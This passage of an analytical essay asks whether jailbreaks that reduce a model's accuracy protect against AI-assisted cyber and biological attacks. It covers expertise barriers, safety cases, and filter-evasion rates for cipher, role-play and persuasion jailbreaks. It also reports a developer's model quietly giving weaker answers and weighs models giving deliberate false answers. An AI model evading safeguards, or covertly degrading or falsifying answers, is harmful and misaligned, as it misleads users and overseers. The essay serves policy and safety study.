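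Feedback also can't make up for a weak model. The same agent solved 12 of the 17 challenges with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 3 with the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, which often lost track of its earlier progress and started again. The effect of a jailbreak therefore depends on what kind of ability it removes. If it only makes an agent fail more often at steps it can retry, the protection is small. Tripling the number of attempts in the RAND follow-up, for example, would still keep the total cost under about $60. If the jailbreak leaves the agent unable to find a workable approach, as Haiku often was, more attempts won't help much.

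None of these studies tested which of the two happens. The large losses on agentic biology tasks came from agents working in cipher, which a role-play jailbreak doesn't require, so those losses may not apply to computer security. But work in plain language is easier to monitor, and Anthropic eventually detected the Chinese state-sponsored campaign.

The challenges in these tests were easier than real attacks in at least two ways. Finding the flag proves that an attempt succeeded, whereas a real attacker may not know whether stolen information is genuine or valuable. Also, nobody was defending the systems. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, and they point out that AI may be helping defenders too. A failed attempt has almost no consequences in an exercise, but it may alert someone on a defended network, so a less accurate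 model would be a greater handicap there.

Agents have continued to improve since these tests. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security task leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded the earlier projections. If the February pace continued, models could complete tasks more than four times as long by December 2026 as they could in February.

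The British Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* also describes those two models as a step change. But attackers may not be able to use the strongest models freely. Anthropic said in its September report that it had found no malicious cyber activity involving its Fable or Mythos models, and that safeguards greatly reduced Mythos's ability to do harmful work. The attackers it caught had used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and the RAND follow-up had already shown that Sonnet and Opus could complete attacks that nearly everyone in the original trial had failed to complete.

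## How much expertise does serious harm still require?

An AI agent can already carry out a simulated cyberattack almost unaided and check whether it worked. A biological project still needs someone to do the physical work and judge the results, and specialists disagree about how much training that person must have. If the work requires years of experience, nearly all novices would fail even with a perfectly accurate model, so the accuracy lost to a jailbreak would hardly matter. If basic skills and good advice are enough, errors in the advice could be one of a novice's main obstacles.

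Most of the disagreement, which predates chatbots, is about tacit knowledge, meaning practical knowledge that cannot be written down. Tucker (2008) called the skills needed for a sophisticated biological attack an unknown. He cited Kathleen Vogel of Cornell University, who had argued that recipes would not be enough without tacit knowledge.

### Why written instructions may not be enough

Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes two Soviet biological weapons that one institute designed and other facilities had to produce. The facilities received extensive protocols and samples, but their staff could not make either weapon without on-site help from its designers. At one facility, in Kazakhstan, production took five years. The visiting designers filled the gaps in the local staff's knowledge, but adapting the procedure to the site's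 equipment, conditions and skills took three years of further experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, argues that a protocol contains only what its authors could put into words. Individuals develop habits over years of practice and may not realise that an experiment depends on them. A team develops shared knowledge that no member has in full, and much of it disappears when the team breaks up. In her view, an AI model just supplies more written instructions, which a novice can't check for errors and would struggle to carry out even if they were perfect.

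In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says analysts wrongly judge biological weapons as they would nuclear ones, by who can get the materials and technology. By that reasoning, biological weapons should be easy to make, because the equipment has many legitimate uses and is on general sale. Her oral history of the American and Soviet programmes led her to conclude that access to materials and technology is not the main barrier. Scholars who reviewed her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* for ISSF, an academic forum on international security, agreed that it had significantly broadened research on the spread of such weapons.

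The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example outside government. Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge* that the cult had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. Its members released what they believed was a biological weapon in Tokyo, but nobody was harmed. Olvera attributes this to the specialists' lack of experience with the particular steps involved. A commenter with laboratory experience replied that the essay exaggerates how delicate most routine work is, and that the cult was too incompetent to tell us much about other groups.

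These cases are good evidence that money, instructions and general scientific training can fall short, but weaker evidence about what a person with a 2026 model could do. The Soviet designers presumably spent some of their time on site answering questions and correcting mistakes, which a good model might now do, and some demonstrating things a model can't. The history doesn't show how much each contributed. The Soviet facilities were also trying to manufacture weapons for a military programme, while a terrorist might settle for something much less reliable.

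### Can a model supply the missing knowledge?

In the RAND report *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (December 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that developers should stop treating tacit knowledge as a barrier. They divide it into abilities that help a technical project succeed, and argue that people can describe each one in words. If so, a language model can describe them too.

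Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the chemistry he needed to build a bomb. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post from a University of Virginia researcher, summarises their report's account of the case. Breivik had no real scientific training and learned mostly from the internet. His notes show that, besides following instructions, he had to choose between alternatives, work around practical limits, and deal with repeated unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey argue that his work was more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses.

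Breivik's case refutes the strongest version of the expertise argument, that nobody could complete a difficult technical project without formal training or a mentor. It doesn't show how often such people succeed, because the report chose a success and nobody knows how many others tried and gave up. It also doesn't show that AI lowers the barrier, since at least one determined person, Breivik, got past a similar one before modern chatbots existed.

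The comparison with virology is also doubtful, because a complex task can still tolerate mistakes. Olvera points out that trace contamination usually matters little in chemistry, whereas in biology a single stray microbe can multiply and ruin a culture. A biological procedure could therefore be easier to get wrong even if it has fewer or simpler steps.

Brent and McKelvey also tested three models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and conclude that models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. But the people asking the questions could recognise a correct answer, so the dialogues show what a knowledgeable person could get from the models. A novice might ask worse questions or fail to act on the answers. In the later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues,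 novices using newer models still mostly failed.

As of December 2026, no published criticism appears to name the report. The closest is Ouagrham-Gormley's objection to analysts who define tacit knowledge as a set of techniques or tips that better tools can turn into text. She accepts that some tacit knowledge is like this, but argues that other kinds pass between people only when they work side by side for a long time, often without either of them noticing. She also criticises assessments that stop at the early stages of a project, since later stages need different skills and can undo earlier successes. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares's September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, reports Brent and McKelvey's argument but concludes from the laboratory trials that tacit knowledge and physical work remain substantial barriers.

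Part of this dispute is about definitions. If knowledge stops being tacit as soon as someone puts it into words, as Brent and McKelvey's definition implies, then no tip a model can give is tacit. It is more useful to ask how much of the knowledge a project needs can be put into words, and some evidence suggests the share is larger than people used to think. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio designed to probe hands-on knowledge. Jasper Götting, whose team made the test, suggests that people may call such knowledge tacit because, without years of experience to connect the scattered pieces, they can't keep them all in mind as a model can.

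The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that models can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge and help with troubleshooting through live video and audio. Zhang and colleagues go further, suggesting that models may be materially lowering the barrier of expertise and tacit knowledge. Their study provides only weak support for the claim about tacit knowledge, because their novices only did written tasks.

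Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has eroded some, but not all, aspects of tacit knowledge, a middle position that fits the evidence better. In the laboratory trial, for example, most novices learned to grow cells with the help of videos, but few could assemble DNA. Rodriguez and colleagues traced part of that failure to bad advice from the models.

### Which skills take years to learn?

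Jia and colleagues divide tacit knowledge into separate skills and estimate how long each takes to learn. The table gives their estimates, which come from their judgment and not from a trial.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
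| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues describe expert judgment as a real barrier for novices, so they agree with Ouagrham-Gormley more than the title of their article suggests. The three years that the facility in Kazakhstan spent adapting its procedure would fit their estimate for that skill. The disagreement is over whether an attacker needs the skills that take longest to learn. Jia and colleagues argue that some expert judgment may be unnecessary for a dangerous outcome, and that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error, while Ouagrham-Gormley thinks a project can't get far without expert judgment.

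Published evidence can't settle this, partly because a detailed answer would help an attacker. Transformer notes that Anthropic has blamed restrictions on information for its limited understanding of who might attempt an attack and what they would need. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* argues that the people who understand the risk best mostly work in laboratories and government and don't write about it publicly. It says these experts see the threat as less imminent than advocacy organisations do, because those organisations have an incentive to focus on the worst case. That may be right, but outsiders can't easily check the experts' views when they aren't published.

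### Where expert checking matters most

A competent reader can catch a mistake in a plan before anyone has spent time or materials on it. But planning is the stage when novices can most easily find substitutes for an expert, since they can use published sources and other models to help check written work. These substitutes are imperfect, and even biologists with PhDs left critical errors in plans they wrote with AI.

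Laboratory work depends more on practice. Many failures are visible, the common ones have documented fixes, and a person can try again. Automation might eventually reduce the need for practical skill too. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which scripts written by an OpenAI model successfully directed a robot to assemble DNA. But Olvera notes that experts must calibrate today's automated systems for each new procedure, and that no legitimate automated laboratory would do the most dangerous steps. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center lists the need for trained personnel, equipment and laboratories among the physical obstacles that still matter, but says these obstacles are weakening.

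Expert judgment is probably hardest to replace when checking whether the product works. A novice who gets a bad test result can't easily tell whether the product or the test failed, and a faulty test can also give a good result. Aum Shinrikyo's members apparently believed they had a working weapon, and someone with the right experience might have told them they did not.

Models cannot yet reliably replace that person. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics, each cut off where the laboratory had to decide what to do next. They graded the agents' proposals against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on the laboratory's actual decision. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one.

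The score may be slightly too low, since another choice could sometimes have been as good as the laboratory's. It is also imprecise, because it comes from 20 tasks with one attempt at each. But these agents started with records that professionals had produced, and a novice's own results would probably be messier. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a test of 100 routine tasks in November 2026, similarly says that earlier benchmarks relied on images and charts chosen for scientific papers, and so may have missed the failed experiments and ambiguous images of ordinary laboratory work.

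Secrecy makes results even harder to confirm. A researcher with a puzzling result can show it to a colleague, repeat the work in another laboratory, or pay a specialist to examine a sample, but any of these would expose someone with criminal intentions. Ouagrham-Gormley writes that most covert programmes start with little relevant expertise and then organise themselves to avoid detection in ways that hinder learning. She adds that in the Iraqi, Soviet and Aum Shinrikyo programmes, the mere prospect of an inspection or police activity could lead staff to stop work, move equipment, or destroy documents and material. A person working alone avoids the risk of informers but has nobody to point out mistakes.

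A chatbot could partly make up for this, because a person can consult it without telling anyone else, although the developer may be monitoring the conversation unless the person is running an open-weight model. That privacy may be more useful to a secretive attacker than the information, much of which is already public. But an attacker who consults nobody else is unusually dependent on the model being right. Interpreting an ambiguous result takes several steps of reasoning, and Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks tend to damage reasoning more than recall. A jailbreak that greatly reduces accuracy could therefore limit novices most when they are interpreting such results, though nobody has tested this.

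However, an attacker can go ahead without a trustworthy test. The attack is then more likely to fail, but with enough attempts some might succeed by luck.

### People with some training

Many people know some biology without being experts, including graduates, laboratory technicians and scientists in neighbouring fields. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. In an early version of the RAND report, posted in June 2025, Brent and McKelvey also criticise benchmarks for overlooking how much AI could help people who already have skills.

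If they are right, the accuracy cost protects less against these people, who would catch more of the errors that a jailbreak introduces. These people might also get more out of the model, because they could sometimes supply hints that a novice usually couldn't. On the tasks that Reilly and colleagues set, a one-sentence hint was enough to show that the agents had knowledge they had failed to use.

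But partial training helps only where it is relevant. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed even though the group had microbiologists, and most of the graduate-trained biologists in Esvelt's experiment accepted a model's mistake about an unfamiliar topic. A biology degree may even make people more confident about topics where it doesn't equip them to check a model's answers.

There are far more novices than partly trained people, which could outweigh novices' lower chance of success. In the simple model of a long task, suppose, with made-up numbers, that a partly trained person using AI gets 90% of steps right and notices half of the errors, while a novice gets 70% right and notices none. The table shows how many novices would have to try per partly trained person to give both groups the same expected number of successes.

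| Steps in the task | No loss of accuracy | 7.7% loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 21 | 30 |
| 20 | 425 | 894 |

On the ten-step task, the 7.7% accuracy loss from jailbreaking cuts a novice's chance of success by 55% and a partly trained person's by 35%. The loss would make both groups less dangerous, but people with training would account for a larger share of the remaining successes.

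Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that American institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. After 40 years at that rate, about 5 million people would have such a degree, or roughly 1 in 50 American adults. The true share is probably lower, because fewer people took these degrees in the past. If novices and partly trained people were equally likely to try, novices would account for most successes on the 10-step task and partly trained people for most on the 20-step task. Because the result depends so heavily on the number of steps, the large number of novices is not by itself a reason to think they are the main danger.

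Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. The article says a disgruntled virologist with AI is more likely to succeed than an untrained person with AI. But lack of skill is clearly not the only thing preventing attacks, since the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and related sciences every year and biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that people with the skills don't necessarily want to use them. She also said it is hard to know whether a lack of knowledge is what holds people back, because there are so few attacks to study.

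There is also no good measurement of how much AI helps trained people at the bench. The written trials have included biologists with PhDs, but no public laboratory trial appears to have compared experienced participants with and without AI. Chan and colleagues mention that junior researchers edited genes successfully with the help of an AI system called CRISPR-GPT, but this doesn't show how they would have done without it. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports a survey in which working scientists said they use AI a great deal but find it less helpful in the laboratory, which suggests that the gain may be limited.

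A trial could fill this gap by giving the same harmless tasks to novices, biology graduates and experienced laboratory workers, with each group split between a jailbroken model and an unrestricted one. If partial training protects people from a jailbreak's errors, participants' results with the two models should differ less as experience increases. Participants should also judge whether each attempt worked before staff tell them, since existing laboratory trials have mainly measured whether people could produce a result.

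### The expertise needed depends on the scale of harm

The expertise argument applies best to killing very large numbers of people with a biological weapon. Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that designing or obtaining a dangerous organism is only the first step. Every later stage requires its own skills and can ruin the earlier work. Errors can therefore cause failure at many points, and the attacker may have no safe way to detect them.

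Past biological attacks have been much smaller. Batalis puts their number at fewer than a couple of dozen in all of history, and the deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Aum Shinrikyo released a biological weapon in Tokyo that harmed nobody, but its chemical attack there in 1995 killed 14 people. The cult's mistakes prevented a much larger disaster. Transformer reports that the death toll could have been in the hundreds if the cult had carried out its original plan.

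A smaller harm may require only a few steps and little or no confirmation that the method works. In the table above, a partly trained person is only about twice as likely as a novice to complete a two-step task, and the 7.7% loss of accuracy changes that ratio very little. But some smaller attacks are more complex, such as Breivik's bombing, which took a long series of demanding steps to prepare.

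AI doesn't necessarily help novices more with tasks that require less expertise. If a task is short and well explained online, a model may add little, with or without a jailbreak. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) nevertheless argues that AI developers underestimate the danger of AI-assisted conventional attacks, especially by people acting alone or in small cells. It compares the death tolls of pairs of terrorist attacks (5 and 168 in one pair, 14 and 130 in another) and attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI could help with.

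Two pairs of attacks are weak evidence, and they differed in other ways, including how many people took part. But the article describes a kind of misuse that the accuracy cost would do little to limit. Much of the help would be organising public information, which takes less reasoning than designing an experiment, so a jailbreak would probably degrade it less. A flawed plan for a conventional attack could still kill people, whereas a single unnoticed error can make a biological weapon harmless.

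## Should developers count the accuracy cost as protection?

Even if lost accuracy holds some novices back, a developer has to decide whether to rely on that effect when releasing a model. The developer can set out this decision in a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to deploy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. The developer can argue that the model isn't capable of causing the harm, or accept that it is and use attempts to break the safeguards as evidence that people would struggle to reach the dangerous abilities.

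A developer whose safety case relied on the accuracy cost would accept that a novice might get past the safeguards, but argue that the jailbroken model would no longer be capable enough to help much. The developer would have to claim that every jailbreak a novice could obtain while the model is available, including those nobody has found yet, would reduce accuracy enough to keep the novice's chance of causing serious harm acceptably low.

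Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked through a case that gives lost accuracy very little credit. Their hypothetical developer pays testers to get past the safeguards, records how long this takes them, and estimates how many novices would be willing to spend that much time. In the calculation, safeguards protect people only by using up an attacker's time:

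chance of success after (working time + time spent on safeguards) = chance of success after the same working time with an unrestricted model

For example, a novice who spends 20 days working with the model and 30 days getting round its safeguards has the same chance of success after 50 days as someone who spent 20 days with an unrestricted model.

Lost accuracy counts as protection only where it shows up in the testers' results. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unrestricted model's answer, so a jailbreak that makes answers worse gets a lower score for the same amount of time. For the worst case, in which the safeguards suddenly stop working, Clymer and colleagues assume the model performs as well as an unrestricted one.

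Counting the accuracy cost as protection affects how quickly a developer thinks it has to act. In a simulation of the worst case, with illustrative numbers, the risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit, and the developer has promised to respond within one month. A developer that expected jailbroken answers to slow attackers down might calculate that it had six months and plan a slower response. If the jailbreak barely reduced accuracy, the risk would pass the limit before the developer acted.

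### One good jailbreak is enough

Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for the most capable models not rely on jailbreaks making those models much worse, mainly because an attacker needs only one good jailbreak, not an average one. They ran each of their jailbreaks on 25 harmful biology requests and checked how often Anthropic's filter failed to block the exchange. The table compares the results for the three models that the filter protects with how much each kind of jailbreak reduced accuracy on harmless questions.

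| Jailbreak | Exchanges the filter did not block | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest attack | 92–100% | Under 5% |
| Closest competitor | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
| Complex ciphers that got through | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most others | Close to zero | Varied widely |

The first column may somewhat overstate how often the attacks succeeded, because the filter would probably also have passed exchanges in which the model itself refused. But the ranking is clear enough, and the attack that got past the filter most often was also among the least damaging to accuracy.

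Developers may not be able to rely on better filters to force attackers into using jailbreaks that reduce a model's accuracy more. Zhu and colleagues compared versions of the strongest attack and found that those better at evading the filter reduced accuracy no more than the others, though they checked this on only one model and one set of questions. Cunningham and colleagues, who built the filter, had warned four months earlier that attackers could probably develop jailbreaks that preserved more of a model's abilities than the ones then known.

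A novice may not be able to get the best jailbreak, though. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the newest filter that Cunningham and colleagues describe, and none found a jailbreak that got all eight target questions answered in as much detail as an unrestricted model would give. Government experts have jailbroken some models much faster. AISI took six hours to find a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked across many requests, according to the think tank CNAS (2026).

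A novice might not recognise which jailbreak reduces accuracy least. One who chooses among several working jailbreaks without knowing how each affects accuracy should expect roughly their average accuracy loss. An average is then informative, provided it covers only jailbreaks that work and that novices can get.

A novice doesn't have to find or test a jailbreak if someone else publishes one. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and that low-skill attackers got past that model's safeguards in 98% to 100% of tests. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated that finding a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of harmful requests would cost $58 for the least secure of four developers' models and more than $14,000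 for the two most secure. These cost estimates measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not how accurate the model's answers would be.

If good jailbreaks are too hard for novices to get, a developer can count that difficulty directly, as the time or money needed to get one, without also assuming that the answers will be bad. The accuracy cost adds protection only if the jailbreaks novices can get consistently make answers less accurate. A developer would have to keep checking this, because one leaked jailbreak could quickly change it.

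Zhu and colleagues say risk assessments shouldn't discount the uplift from a jailbroken model unless they test the specific combination of model, jailbreak and task. A developer could therefore reasonably use a measured accuracy loss to decide how urgently to fix a known jailbreak, but using the same measurement as reassurance about jailbreaks it has never seen is much harder to justify.

### How developers grade a jailbroken answer

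Anthropic's testing already includes a rough allowance for lost quality. For each dangerous question, language models list the points a useful answer would contain and check how many a jailbroken answer includes. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the jailbroken answer counts as harmful if it covers at least half as many points as an unrestricted model's answer.

This grading method is cautious about moderate losses, since it counts an answer that leaves out 45% of the detail the same as a complete one. It is less cautious about large losses, because an answer with nine points might contain the one the person was missing, or the person might ask again and get more. Like the earlier grading methods, it measures detail better than correctness.

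The threshold also affects which jailbreaks researchers can study. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Anthropic's filters, acknowledges that testers were paid once their answers reached half the detail of an unrestricted model's. After that, they had little financial reason to improve a jailbreak. Many of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues later tested came from Anthropic's bug bounty, so the average accuracy losses may be higher than they would have been if the same people had had a different incentive.

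In the same paper, Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to argue that safeguards could reduce uplift by several orders of magnitude when a process has many steps. They call the model illustrative, since it treats the steps as independent and equally difficult, as the earlier ten-step example did.

For computer security, Anthropic's draft severity scale compares a jailbreak's output with what attackers can already get elsewhere. Unreliable output lowers the score, but so does correct output that has become widely available. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds a serious software flaw. The jailbreak scores high on capability gain if no other tool can find the flaw, and zero once every security scanner can.

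This distinction was central to a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered it to block all foreign nationals from using them (also reported by the German broadcaster DW). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and produced code showing how to exploit one of them.

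Anthropic then tested other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic added a filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

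Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and it says the government's letter gave no details of the concern. But if its account is right, the jailbroken answers were accurate and still gave attackers almost nothing new. The size of the accuracy loss therefore doesn't prove whether a jailbreak is dangerous or harmless.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic defended the model by saying it had tried to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to catch successful ones through monitoring. This defence did not depend on jailbroken answers being worse. It is consistent with the advice from Zhu and colleagues, but its emphasis differs from 2025, when the company wrote that jailbreaks that greatly reduce a model's capabilities were unlikely to help an attacker.

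It is less clear whether the risk estimates in recent system cards assume any loss of accuracy. Anthropic's September 2026 card describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. We can't tell from that description whether the estimates assume a loss, but comparing a jailbroken Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 on the same tasks would be a good way to measure it. Developers could clear this up by stating what loss they assume, if any, and which jailbreak it comes from.

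### Where there is no accuracy to lose

A person who gets an answer without a jailbreak avoids the loss of accuracy that jailbreaking can cause. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of AI users in their written biology study gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, and they conclude from this that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use in realistic situations. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since many of the test questions may not have triggered the safeguards.

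Whether the safeguards didn't recognise the questions as dangerous or the questions weren't dangerous on their own, the participants got the models' normal answers, without the accuracy cost of a jailbreak. A harmful project could include many such questions, because much of the biology it requires is the same as in ordinary research. The accuracy cost would then affect only the parts of the project that trigger the safeguards. Those could still be the parts that matter most, and a novice who got good answers to everything else might fail on them.

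Developers can make more questions trigger the safeguards, but only by also blocking more legitimate users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with filters that deliberately blocked many requests it considered probably harmless. In August 2026, it explained that it had then spent several weeks rewriting the rules for its biology filter to allow more benign uses. Defenders need to find security flaws, so Anthropic doesn't aim to stop Fable 5 from finding those that other widely available tools can already find. Attackers can therefore get the same help at full accuracy.

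Some people may also get past safeguards in ordinary conversation. *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (Klempner, 2026) describes tests by Alice, the AI safety company Klempner works for, in which researchers used persuasion instead of technical tricks. Specialists judged some of the resulting answers both highly unsafe and detailed enough to act on. Persuasion still counts as a jailbreak if the model was meant to refuse, but it probably reduces accuracy only slightly, because the model can read and reason in plain language. Klempner doesn't report how often the tests succeeded, and Alice didn't compare the answers with those of an unrestricted model.

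Open-weight models are the clearest exception, because retraining can stop them refusing with little loss of accuracy. Once one person has shared a retrained version, anyone can download it, and the developer can't monitor conversations or fix the problem later. An attacker's main disadvantage is that the best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest commercial ones. Klempner says the gap is widest on the hardest technical tasks, but gives no measurement.

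This gap limits how much protection a commercial developer can get from the accuracy cost, because an attacker can switch when a jailbroken model becomes the worse option:

largest useful accuracy cost = (commercial model's normal accuracy − open-weight model's accuracy) ÷ commercial model's normal accuracy

Suppose a commercial model normally gets 90% of the answers right on some task and an unrestricted open-weight model gets 80%. A jailbreak that reduces the commercial model to 60% has an accuracy cost of 33%. But an attacker who switches to the open-weight model still gets 80% right, only 11% below the commercial model's normal accuracy. Any loss beyond that 11% protects only against people who don't know about the open-weight model or can't use it. The 11% also shrinks whenever a better open-weight model comes out.

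Some people would probably not switch to an open-weight model. Klempner argues that each time the effort needed for an attack doubles, about half of the would-be attackers give up, and that switching is enough to double it. By the same rule, errors could deter people even when an attack remains possible. In the earlier ten-step example, someone who can test every step needs about 17 attempts after a 33.1% loss of accuracy, instead of 11. If effort rose in proportion to the number of attempts, about a third of attackers would give up.

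That would be a real benefit, but it is too uncertain to support a safety case. The rule is a generalisation about extremists, and developers should worry most about attackers who are unusually persistent. The calculation also starts from the loss for the weakest model Zhu and colleagues tested, and with a 2% loss hardly anyone would drop out.

### Giving wrong answers on purpose

A developer could try to create an accuracy cost deliberately by having the model give plausible wrong answers instead of refusing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this would deter misuse better than refusals do. Their suggestion is untested but not far-fetched, since people without feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues kept following an assistant that had always been wrong. A refusal also shows anyone searching for a jailbreak that the latest attempt has failed, which a convincing false answer would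 hide.

However, the model can mislead only the people its safeguards catch. An attacker whose jailbreak goes undetected still gets the real answer. The policy might make such jailbreaks harder to find, but it would add no protection once someone had found one. It would also work worst where answers are easy to test, as in much of computer security, and against people with enough training to recognise the error.

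Legitimate users would receive most of the false answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that their newest filter flags 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or 500 requests in a million. Nobody knows how many of those come from people planning harm, but if there were 10 such requests in every million and the filter caught them all, the other 490 false answers, or 98%, would go to people who had done nothing wrong. Many of them would presumably be scientists, doctors or security staff, who have the most reason to ask questions that resemble dangerous ones.

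A researcher who gets a refusal loses some time and knows to look elsewhere, but one who gets a convincing false answer might ruin an experiment, leave a software flaw in place, or mishandle something hazardous. A false answer could also put people near a would-be attacker at risk, because a procedure that fails to produce a weapon can still cause an accident. To avoid these harms, the developer would have to make sure that its wrong answers caused no harm, which is difficult when it can't see what the user is doing.

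Anthropic has already drawn criticism for a milder version of this. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that, according to its system card, the model would quietly give weaker answers to some requests about developing advanced AI. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers, including some who usually support the company's approach to safety, objected that users wouldn't know they were getting weaker answers. Within about a day of the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible.

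The policy covered AI development rather than weapons, and the company described it as limiting the model's effectiveness, not as giving false information. People might accept more deception if the aim were to stop a biological attack. But most of the objections Goldman reports were about trust in the tool, and deliberate falsehoods would damage that trust more than weak answers did. If users knew that a model sometimes gave deliberately false answers about biology, they would have reason to doubt its correct answers too, including its safety warnings.

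Deliberate errors would also make models harder to evaluate. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues depends on the model behaving in tests as it does in use. If a model has learned to give convincing wrong answers to dangerous questions, a low score might mean that it can't answer correctly or that it has been trained not to, and testers would need an unrestricted version to tell the difference. Training a model to deceive some users might also make it more likely to deceive others. Nobody appears to have tested whether this kind of policy has that effect, but it is a serious risk to take for an unproven benefit.

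A developer can reduce what a suspicious user gets without lying about it. When Fable 5's filters block a biology or cybersecurity request, the user sees a notice and a less capable model handles the request. The notice shows that a filter caught the request, so an attacker may try another model, but a legitimate user also knows that a better answer may exist.
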